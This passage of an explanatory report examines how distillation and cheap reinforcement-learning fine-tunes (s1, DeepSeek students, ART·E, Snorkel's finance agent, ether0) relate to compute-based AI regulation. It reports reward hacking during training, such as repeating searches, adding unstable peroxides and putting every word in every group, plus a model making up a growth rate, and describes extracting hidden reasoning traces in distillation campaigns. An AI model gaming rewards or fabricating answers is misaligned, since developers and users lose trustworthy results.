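The experiment did not test distillation and reinforcement learning together. DeepSeek deliberately left reinforcement learning out of its students' training, though it expected that adding it would improve them substantially. DeepScaleR applied reinforcement learning to a distilled student a few weeks later.

### s1 and its 1,000 examples

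Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, asked how few examples would do. The team, based mainly at Stanford, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had one of Google's Gemini models write a trace and an answer for each. They then cut the set down in stages:

1. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581.
2. They removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496.
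3. They sorted the rest by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 subjects. (They had already set aside 384 of these from sources they trusted.)

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for the similar H800, that would cost about $14. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

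Making the model reason for longer led it to answer another two questions correctly, for a score of 56.7%. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the program suppressed the stop marker and inserted the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This uses extra compute each time the model answers, which training-compute thresholds don't count. The teacher scored 60.0%. DeepSeek's student with the same number of parameters scored 72.6% after training on 800 times as many examples.

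Muennighoff and colleagues then repeated the training with other selections to see whether their choice of examples mattered. These scores are without the inserted "Wait":

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for variety only | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
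| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the full set took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many, and the resulting model answered one more AIME question correctly. Training on examples chosen only for variety did not change the AIME score. Small differences mean little with 30 questions and one attempt at each, but the variety-only set's shortfall, with a 95% interval of 10 to 40 points, is too large to be due to chance.

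Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples suffice because the base model was already exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and the fine-tuning merely activates it. If so, the 7 GPU-hours of fine-tuning added very little ability, and most of the skill came from Alibaba's pretraining.

The team graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers as correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. If the teacher model is good enough, distillation apparently doesn't need the answer-checking program that a verifiable reward requires. The experiment supports this only for exam questions in maths and science.

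### Whose compute counts

A general formula for the compute behind a distilled model has three terms:

C = C_student + g × C_data + t × C_teacher

C_data is the compute the teacher used to generate the training examples, and C_teacher is the compute used to train the teacher. The factors g and t set the fraction of each that counts, from 0 to 1. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of how to divide a compute budget between teacher and student, analyzes several scenarios of this kind. When the teacher's training counts, the student's optimal share of the budget grows as the budget rises.

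DeepSeek published enough to fill in the formula for its 32-billion-parameter student. The hardware figures assume that H800 chips ran at their full rated speed, so they are upper limits:

- **Fine-tuning the student:** 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, as calculated above.
- **Generating the examples:** 5,000 GPU-hours, or at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.
- **Reinforcement learning for the teacher:** 142,000 GPU-hours, or at most 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This covers R1 and R1-Zero, an earlier version whose solutions helped to train it.
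- **Pretraining the teacher:** 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and read 14.8 trillion tokens.
- **Pretraining the student's own base:** 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for 32 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

The totals depend heavily on where the count stops:

| What is counted | Without the student's pretraining | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Student's fine-tuning | 2.5 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
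| and the generation of the examples | 2 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| and the teacher's reinforcement learning | 5.3 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| and the teacher's pretraining | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 |

The widest count is almost 3,000 times the narrowest but is still below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. R1 itself is also below the threshold, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. For the 32-billion-parameter student, including the teacher's compute only doubles the total, because pretraining the student's base model took about as much compute as pretraining the teacher's. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, it raises the total more than twentyfold, from 1.7 × 10^23 to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

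Setting t at 1 would have strange results with a larger teacher. If a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, every student trained on its answers would count as a frontier model, even one that a university group trained in 26 minutes. With a thousand such students, the same 10^26 FLOP would be counted a thousand times.

The alternative is to assign each student a share of the teacher's training compute, but any rule for dividing it is arbitrary. An equal split among DeepSeek's six students gives each 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP of R1's training. If shares were instead proportional to the tokens R1 generated, and R1 had written 10 trillion tokens for all its users, the 4.3 billion tokens in the training set would account for 0.04% of the total, or 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Under that rule, a student of a heavily used teacher is assigned almost none of the teacher's training compute.

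Counting only the generation of the examples is easier to defend, since that work was done for the student. The EU's Act includes synthetic data in cumulative compute, while New York's original bill named distilled models outright. But generating the examples usually takes little compute. If Gemini had used as many parameters per token as R1 and written 5,000 tokens per question, all 59,029 traces for s1 would have taken about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly as much as the 26-minute training run. The s1 team could not have calculated the true figure, because Google has not published the model's size. A developer who buys answers from a closed teacher knows neither C_data nor C_teacher, so if a law counts them, the developer can't work out in advance whether it applies. That predictability is one of the main attractions of using compute as a threshold.

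Researchers tend to report only the first term. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores every token. It reports 16 to 37 GPU-hours for its main student runs and states that this excludes the reinforcement learning used to prepare the teacher. The exclusion is reasonable when comparing ways to train a student, but the figure would badly mislead anyone who took it as the compute needed to produce the ability from scratch.

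### Control over the teacher

Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that distillation spreads abilities a teacher model already has, and that s1 and all six DeepSeek students scored below their teachers. If the law requires the developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous abilities, the tests also indicate what its students might learn. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests, hide the reasoning traces and close suspicious accounts. Reinforcement learning can improve a student somewhat further, as it did for DeepScaleR, but the student would start out much weaker if it couldn't train on the teacher's answers.

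OpenAI has tested part of this defence. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats distillation as a safety problem, particularly in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that saw the exact reasoning traces did better than those that saw summaries (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI also reported that 54.0% of attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If the attempts are independent, collecting 1,000 traces would have taken about 1,900 tries against the older model and half a million against the newer one, which OpenAI would be much more likely to notice. The rates come from OpenAI's own set of attacks, and an attacker may find others.

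O’Shei objects to hiding the traces because honest users pay for these tokens and need them to see when an automated process is going wrong.

Detecting distillation is hardest when the project is small. A provider can spot millions of requests from a rival company, but a thousand ordinary-looking requests, enough to train a model like s1, would go unnoticed among those from other customers. Refusing to answer dangerous questions would still help, if the model recognises them.

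Open teachers leave a larger gap. Anyone can download R1, run it privately and collect complete traces, and no one can withdraw it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the s1 team soon replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the next version of their model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observes that strong open models remove the need to use Claude or GPT as teachers, and adds that they may also be easier to distil from because developers can modify them (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). A rule for teachers above 10^25 FLOP would not have covered R1 by the count above, so the reply works best for closed models well above the threshold.

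### The 2026 dispute over American models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic said distillation is a legitimate method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models, but warned that models trained this way were unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. By September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

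OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign, first seen in early July. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into repeating reasoning that the company had meant to keep hidden, but they did not break into its systems.

The American government took the companies' side. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), which named six China-based companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. It described networks of resellers that hid where requests came from, and recommended countermeasures. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the charges were groundless and that distillation was a neutral technique used around the world, including in the United States. It threatened to retaliate against any sanctions (Chen and Li,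 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

Binding measures came more slowly. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. The laboratories provided most of the defence against distillation themselves. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique for extracting hidden reasoning. The restrictions partly moved the problem to other companies. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models instead.

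Nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress distillation explains. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic told American policymakers that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation, and asked for tighter export controls. Anthropic competes with those rivals, so it has an interest in the answer. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's output is an efficient way to start a model reasoning, but denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation completely would set Chinese labs back only temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. Lambert complained in *The Distillation Panic* (2026)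 that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard technique with the abuse of interfaces, and that this confusion was shaping legislation.

DeepSeek's account also conflicts with the advisory, which alleges organised campaigns to train both R1 and the earlier V3. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately using synthetic data, but acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. No one can count the compute that reaches a student model this way.

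Anthropic's first figure, 16 million exchanges, is 20 times the number of samples used to train DeepSeek's six student models. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion tokens, about 0.5% of what V3's base model was pretrained on. Data on that scale could transform a model's fine-tuning but could not replace its pretraining. This fits the middle position taken in an investor's essay from Sequoia Capital. *America's Open-Model Paradox* credits Chinese laboratories with strong base models and researchers, and argues that distillation shortens the costly last stretch to near-frontier performance.

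Compute still matters on that view, but less than a simple comparison of budgets implies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American limits on chip sales are meant to preserve such gaps, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) notes that wider distillation could undercut those limits. ByteDance offers a partial comparison, because its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026).

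Benchmarks may overstate how much a student has learned. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that copying the visible behaviour of a model trained by reinforcement learning works badly over long tasks. A small mistake can lead the student into a situation that the teacher's traces never covered and from which it has not learned to recover. On-policy distillation should reduce this weakness, because the teacher scores the student's own attempts, including its mistakes. The method requires a teacher that can score each token, which is easiest to arrange with an open model or one's own.

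## Models trained for one job: email search, financial analysis and chemistry

Reinforcement learning can give a model practice in recovering from mistakes, which distillation often lacks. This requires developers to build an environment, a program that carries out each action the model takes and returns the result. Between April 2025 and February 2026, three groups announced small models trained by reinforcement learning for practical work outside competition maths. OpenPipe, a start-up that made model-training tools, built the email-search agent ART·E. Snorkel AI, which sells training data, worked with Berkeley researchers on a financial-analysis agent. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, trained the chemistry model ether0. Each group reported that its model outscored general-purpose models that had cost far more to train.

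### ART·E

ART·E answers questions such as "When is Sherry's move to Portland targeted for?" by searching an inbox. According to ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025), it has three tools: one returns up to ten emails that match a set of keywords, one opens an email, and one submits the final answer with its sources. It must finish within ten steps.

To train it, OpenPipe needed realistic inboxes and questions with known answers. The inboxes came from Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public through the investigations that followed its collapse in 2001. OpenPipe gave batches of these emails to a large commercial model, asked it to write questions that the emails answered, and filtered out those that no real user would ask. This produced about 4,000 questions, from 20 inboxes for training and eight others for testing.

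The base model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. At each training step, it made four attempts at each of 12 questions, and another language model compared its answers with the known correct ones. Correct answers received the highest reward, with a small bonus for taking fewer steps. Admitting failure received a higher reward than giving a wrong answer, which discouraged the model from making things up. The GRPO algorithm then used these rewards to update the model.

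In *How to Train Your Agent*, a talk on the project, Corbitt (2025) reported that ART·E's accuracy rose from about 40% to 96%. OpenAI's o3, the best of the four commercial models tested, scored 90%. A thousand searches cost $55 with o3 and $8 with the smaller o4-mini, and ART·E cost roughly a tenth as much as o4-mini.

The training run took less than a day on one H100 chip and cost about $80, not counting about a week of work by an experienced engineer. The team did 15 runs while adjusting the settings. If they all cost the same, the 15 runs still cost only about $1,200 in total.

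ART·E's lead over o3 is less certain than the low cost. OpenPipe measured progress during training on 100 questions. If the final scores come from the same set, ART·E answered six more correctly than o3, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so chance could explain it. The result is good evidence that ART·E roughly matched o3 at this task, and weaker evidence that it was better.

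### Snorkel's financial analyst

The Snorkel agent answers questions about the annual reports that American companies file with the securities regulator. The reports' tables are in a database, and the agent has tools to list a company's tables, describe a table's columns, run SQL queries and do arithmetic. It cannot read the reports directly.

The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, also from Alibaba. The Berkeley team behind DeepScaleR trained it on 4,030 questions with its own open-source framework, rLLM. Language models, mostly the small GPT-5-nano, again graded the answers. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) puts the cost at under $500 per run on eight H100s. ZenML's *Using RL to Make a 4B Parameter Model Outperform a 235B* (2026) reports that the run took 21 hours and notes that the price excludes the work of preparing the data.

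The "giant" in the title is Qwen3-235B, from the same family as the base model. Crawford (2026), in *Stop Making Models Bigger, Make Them Behave*, showed how it failed when asked how much YouTube's advertising revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. The model had not listed the available tables, so it queried one that did not exist. After an error message, it guessed another wrong name, then made up a growth rate. The calculation would have been easy, but the model never obtained the two revenue figures.

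The trained 4-billion-parameter model listed the tables, looked up the columns of the relevant one and wrote a query. It too made a mistake, naming a column that did not exist, but it read the error message, corrected the name and found the answer.

These habits carried over to harder questions. The team tried training on questions that needed one table, on a mixture of one-table and multi-table questions, and on one-table questions followed by multi-table ones. Training on one-table questions alone worked best, scoring 66.3% on an internal test, compared with 64.8% for the sequence and 61.6% for the mixture.

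The scores below, in percent, come from the model's documentation, Hugging Face's *rLLM-FinQA-4B*, and from two public leaderboards, Snorkel AI's *SnorkelFinance* and Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning*:

| Model | Main test (290 questions) | Harder test (79 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 27.9 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 59.7 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.4 | 18.9 |
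| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 34.6 |
| o3-mini | 63.8 | 30.4 |
| o3 | 81 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81 | 51 |

Training more than doubled the small model's score on the main test, a gain far too large to be chance. The trained model leads Qwen3-235B by 24 questions out of 290, about twice the standard error. On the harder test it leads by only six questions, which could easily be chance.

Qwen3-235B was also a weak baseline. It ranked 20th of 28 models on Snorkel's own leaderboard, and ZenML reports that the comparison used a quantized version, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory and can lose some accuracy. The small trained model overtook this much larger one but did not match the frontier. It was 21 points behind o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released months before the announcement.

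### ether0

FutureHouse's model works with molecules written as text. In the standard notation, ethanol is written CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left out. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) assembled 640,730 problems of 375 kinds for *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. Some involve finding a molecule with a given formula, or a change that would make a molecule dissolve more easily in water. Others involve predicting what a reaction will produce, working out how to make a molecule from ingredients that can be bought, or identifying which of several molecules has a certain smell.

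A program can check a formula exactly, but it cannot measure how well a new molecule dissolves, so the reward for solubility came from a separate model that predicts it. For proposed syntheses, another model predicted what the reaction would produce.

Training took four stages, starting from the French company Mistral's Mistral-Small-24B:

1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning traces for a sample of the problems. The team shortened them and fine-tuned the base model on 14,021 of them. As with s1, the team kept wrong answers, since R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many categories.
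2. The team trained seven specialist models with GRPO, each on one group of related tasks.
3. It fine-tuned a single model on 186,010 sequences, mainly correct solutions that the specialists had written during their training.
4. That model went through reinforcement learning on all the tasks together, on 384 H100s for four days.

The last stage alone used 36,864 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $74,000, more than 900 times as much as ART·E's run. A cloud company donated much of the computing.

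On questions that asked for a molecule or a reaction, ether0 scored higher in every category than o1, Claude, two specialised chemistry models and four human chemists. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. After 46,000 training examples, it correctly predicted the products of 70% of reactions, compared with 64.1% for an older, well-known program built only for this purpose and trained on nearly 480,000 reactions.

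Three of the chemists had doctorates and the fourth was a doctoral student. They could use drawing software but could not look anything up, and the team left out questions they judged impossible without other tools. A working chemist has databases and prediction software, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether ether0 could replace one.

The solubility scores have a different weakness, because they come from the same predictor that was used to reward ether0 during training. A high score shows that ether0 learned to propose molecules that the predictor scores well, but only laboratory measurements could show whether those molecules dissolve as intended.

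### Training compute

An H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, which gives an upper limit for each run:

| Training run | Chips and time | FLOP, at most | How far below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART·E | 1 H100, under a day | 8.6 × 10^19 | over 100,000 times |
| Snorkel's agent | 8 H100s, 21 hours | 6.0 × 10^20 | 17,000 times |
| ether0, last stage | 384 H100s, 4 days | 1.3 × 10^23 | 75 times |

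Counting tokens gives a much smaller figure for ether0. The last stage had 434 steps, with 768 problems per step and four attempts per problem. If every attempt had reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, the total would be 5.5 billion tokens, or about 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the figure from chip time.

None of the three comes near a threshold even when the compute used to pretrain its base model is included. Pretraining Qwen2.5-14B on 18 trillion tokens took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the European threshold. A 24-billion-parameter model would need about 69 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach that threshold, nearly four times as many as Qwen2.5-14B used.

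### Rewards, environments and familiar questions

All three projects depended on a grader that could score a very large number of attempts without human help. Building one is hard because reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior that scores well, whether or not the developers intended it. In an early version of ART·E, OpenPipe gave partial credit for taking more steps, to encourage exploration, and the model learned to repeat its last search until it ran out of steps. FutureHouse found ether0 adding peroxides, which are often unstable, to bring a molecule's oxygen count up to the required number, so the team had to reject any molecule containing rings or groups of atoms that did not appear in known compounds.

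Corbitt describes a similar failure in a word puzzle that requires sorting 16 words into four groups. The reward rose suddenly and the model seemed to have made a breakthrough, but it was putting every word in every group, and the checking program did not count the words in each group. Someone skilled has to read the model's outputs to catch such failures, and neither the $80 nor the FLOP count includes that labour.

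The environment must also be cheap to run and similar to the real task. A copy of an inbox or a database behaves much like the original, so a model can practice the real job on the copy. Chemistry is harder to simulate because the predictors that replace laboratory tests can be wrong. For many properties no good predictor exists, so FutureHouse used multiple-choice questions about molecules that chemists had already measured.

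Finally, the test questions resembled the training questions. ART·E's test used different inboxes, but they came from the same company and the questions came from the same process. FutureHouse took care to keep the test molecules out of the training set, but both sets came from the same databases and used the same kinds of question. Snorkel's test was somewhat more demanding. Financial experts curated its questions, and the harder set required several tables, while the agent had trained on single-table questions.

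The best evidence on how these models perform outside their trained task concerns ether0. Narayanan and colleagues report that the training removed the base model's general ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They did not expect ether0 to do well in inorganic chemistry, and they had not trained it to use tools. Its skill was uneven even within organic chemistry. *Chem-R* (2025), which presents a rival 8-billion-parameter model, reports results for ether0 on a different set of chemistry tasks. Four of ether0's nine scores are 0.04 or lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rival model did better than both ether0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though on tests that its own developers had selected.

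A small test on FutureHouse's own multiple-choice questions was also less favorable to ether0 than the headline results. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a research hackathon, describes a test in which a team at Fordham gave 75 of the questions to three models. ether0 solved 25 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 12. DeepSeek-R1, the general model whose traces were used to start ether0's training, solved 24.

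### When the seller writes the test

OpenPipe and Snorkel both had a commercial interest in their results. OpenPipe trained ART·E with its own software library, which Corbitt recommended at the end of the talk. Snorkel sells training environments and expert-written data, and its announcement ends by inviting readers to ask about buying them. Snorkel also suggests that a firm with 50,000 analyst queries a month could cut costs by 90%.

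The evidence could be biased even if neither company reported anything false. A company can pick a task on which general models do badly, write the questions, decide which rival to name in the title and publish only if its small model wins. Snorkel's agent beat its chosen rival, Qwen3-235B, by eight points, but would have lost to o3 by 21. To its credit, Snorkel published the leaderboard showing this and acknowledged in a later article that closed frontier models are "more accurate", although it criticised them for making unnecessary queries.

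A cruder example is *Small Fine-tuned Models are All You Need* (Webb, 2025), from Oumi, which sells a fine-tuning platform. It calls the evidence that small fine-tuned models can beat models like GPT-5 "overwhelming", but the study it describes dates from 2024 and made the comparison with GPT-4. Six of ten small models beat GPT-4 on average over 31 tasks, but the fine-tuned models did less well against it in programming and mathematics, the fields closest to the abilities that worry regulators.

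FutureHouse is a non-profit, but it too wrote its own test and chose the comparisons. Its model looked weaker when others examined it. Whether a developer wrote its own test may matter more than whether it has a commercial interest in the result.

### Narrow models against the frontier of 2026

Narrow fine-tunes have beaten newer general models by wide margins in some more recent studies. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) covers relation extraction, which means labelling how two things mentioned in a text are connected, such as a person and an employer. A tuned 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and beat both on all seven datasets. None of the three was given worked examples in the prompt, but the small model had been trained on many.

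This inequality is the usual objection to such comparisons, and *OraclePhys* (2026) partly addresses it. The task was to find the critical storey in a simulated building. With 32 worked examples, Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than a simple engineering formula. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 structures beat Claude by 30 percentage points. Claude still had far fewer examples, so the study is better evidence of the value of the extra training data than of a limit on what Claude could learn.

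In some of these tasks, the general model scores lower partly because it hasn't learned the task's conventions. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system that sorts documents into 51 subcategories. Frontier models trailed the tuned model by 15 to 20 points, partly because they produced labels that were not on the list. Fine-tuning raised the base model's score by 8.7 points on broad categories and by 29.2 points on the prescribed subcategories. Qwen3-235B made a similar error when it guessed at table names. Fine-tuning fixes such problems cheaply because the model has to learn conventions rather than a difficult skill.

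The advantage shrinks when the test data differ from the training data. On real documents from outside the project, the security classifier's lead fell to 7.4 points. Huynh and Pham (2026) found a more troubling case in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to recognise posts from a forum about anxiety and compared it with five other systems. The best of those five, a frontier model, scored 84.6 out of 100. Most of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When the researchers deleted these words, the tuned model lost 25.4 points, more than any other system, while a frontier model with no extra training lost only 8.6. The tuned model had learned to use the words as a shortcut, which an ordinary test would not have revealed.

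A model specialised in a field can still do poorly on tasks in that field that it wasn't trained for. *RxnOptBench* (2026) tests whether models can choose the best conditions for a chemical reaction. Models specialised in chemistry did no better than random guessing, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 36.8%. Frontier models also beat the chemistry models on *oMeBench* (2025), which tests whether models can give the steps by which a reaction happens. The survey *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) similarly finds that training for particular tasks works, but that gains on the matching benchmark can overstate how much carries over to new settings.

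The base model also needs room to improve. ART·E's base already answered about 40% of the questions correctly and Snorkel's 28%, so GRPO had both successes and failures to compare from the start. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports no improvement from reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained heavily to reason. The paper suggests that such a small, highly optimised model had little capacity left for a new speciality.

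Long tasks with many tools remain difficult for small models. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), models of 4 and 7 billion parameters scored between 2 and 3 out of 10 on such tasks before reinforcement learning. Afterward they came close to the 4.38 scored by Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model used as the frontier baseline. But 4.38 is less than half the maximum score, and Kimi was nine points behind o3 and GPT-5 on Snorkel's main financial test.

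A narrow fine-tune is therefore most likely to match a frontier model on short, repetitive work with fixed conventions, where a program can mark the answers and the base model already succeeds some of the time. If a dangerous task fits this description, a model could be trained to do it for hundreds of dollars, plus the labour of building the grader and the environment. The fine-tune may not keep up, since general models also improve at using tools. Snorkel has archived both of its original financial tests, and the leading model, Grok 4.6, scores only 25.1% on the replacement.

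## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what the base model has

Before OpenPipe trained ART·E, its base model answered about 40% of the email questions correctly. Training raised that to 96%, but those two figures don't show whether the model learned something new or became more reliable at what it could already do sometimes.

If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities from pretraining, the base model's compute limits what any RL fine-tune can do, and a threshold on base models remains effective. If it adds abilities, cheap later training could make a base model far below the threshold dangerous. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that models become more capable through more pretraining, just as the major companies were turning to other methods.

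### Pass@k

Researchers study this question by giving a model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 roughly indicates which problems the model can solve at all.

To estimate pass@k for a problem, a researcher samples n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c:

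pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. This estimate is steadier than sampling five answers once and checking whether any is correct, because it uses all ten.

Suppose a test has four problems, and reinforcement learning changes the chance of solving each one in a single attempt as follows:

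| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 50% | 95% |
| Problem B | 10% | 70% |
| Problem C | 2% | 35% |
| Problem D | 0% | 0% |
| **Pass@1 (average)** | 15.5% | 50% |
| **Pass@256 (average)** | 75% | 75% |

Accuracy more than tripled, but with 256 attempts both models solve A, B and C almost every time and never solve D. The training made the model more efficient without widening the range of problems it can solve. If training had reduced the chance of solving C from 2% to zero, pass@1 would still have risen, to 41%, but pass@256 would have fallen to 50%.

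Pass@k gives no sharp boundary between having an ability and lacking it. A model that fails a problem 256 times might solve it on the thousandth attempt, and with an extremely large number of attempts, even random text would include a correct solution.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only draws out existing ability comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at Tsinghua University, compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images.

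The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each model had one attempt or a few per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also ran the training themselves. As it progressed, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) steadily fell.

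A base model could reach a right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school-level maths questions. The pattern was the same in programming, where luck is also an unlikely explanation because a solution must pass a whole set of tests. Memorisation is harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues found that a Qwen maths model could complete some AIME 2024 problems word for word, and a model trained on a solution may well reproduce it once in several hundred attempts.

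*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model from which Weibo built VibeThinker-1.5B. It examines 29 school-level maths problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the early gain came from learning to present answers in the required format. But another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when marking ignored the format, so longer training did improve the model's reasoning somewhat.

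Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, did seem to add ability. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested, and they concluded that it had learned new ways of reasoning from the teacher model's solutions.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability

Nvidia's ProRL, also from 2025, is the usual counterexample. Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than was then common and on more varied tasks. On some of those tasks, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts each was allowed per problem. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) summarise ProRL as claiming that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. ProRL's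 result is compatible with that of Yue and colleagues, who tested shorter runs and left open whether larger ones would eventually surpass the base model.

The fall in pass@256 may also be a side effect of how developers choose training problems. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), ordinary training teaches the model to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, but it loses the ability to solve others as it keeps practising what it already does well. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved more often tended to lower pass@256.

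Abdulsalam and colleagues at University College London built an artificial task to find out where a new ability comes from. They pretrained a small model from scratch on simple rules for replacing strings of symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. They then trained it with GRPO to reduce a long string to a single symbol, rewarding only the final answer. On the hardest problems, applying the rules one at a time took more text than the model could write.

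The pretrained model solved 17.5% of the 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, which none of its pretraining examples had demonstrated. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made a similar advance in simplifying logic circuits. The length limit qualifies the result, because the pretrained model might have solved more of the problems by the slower method if it had more room to write. Still, reinforcement learning did more than make an existing method reliable, since the model learned a shorter method that works on new problems.

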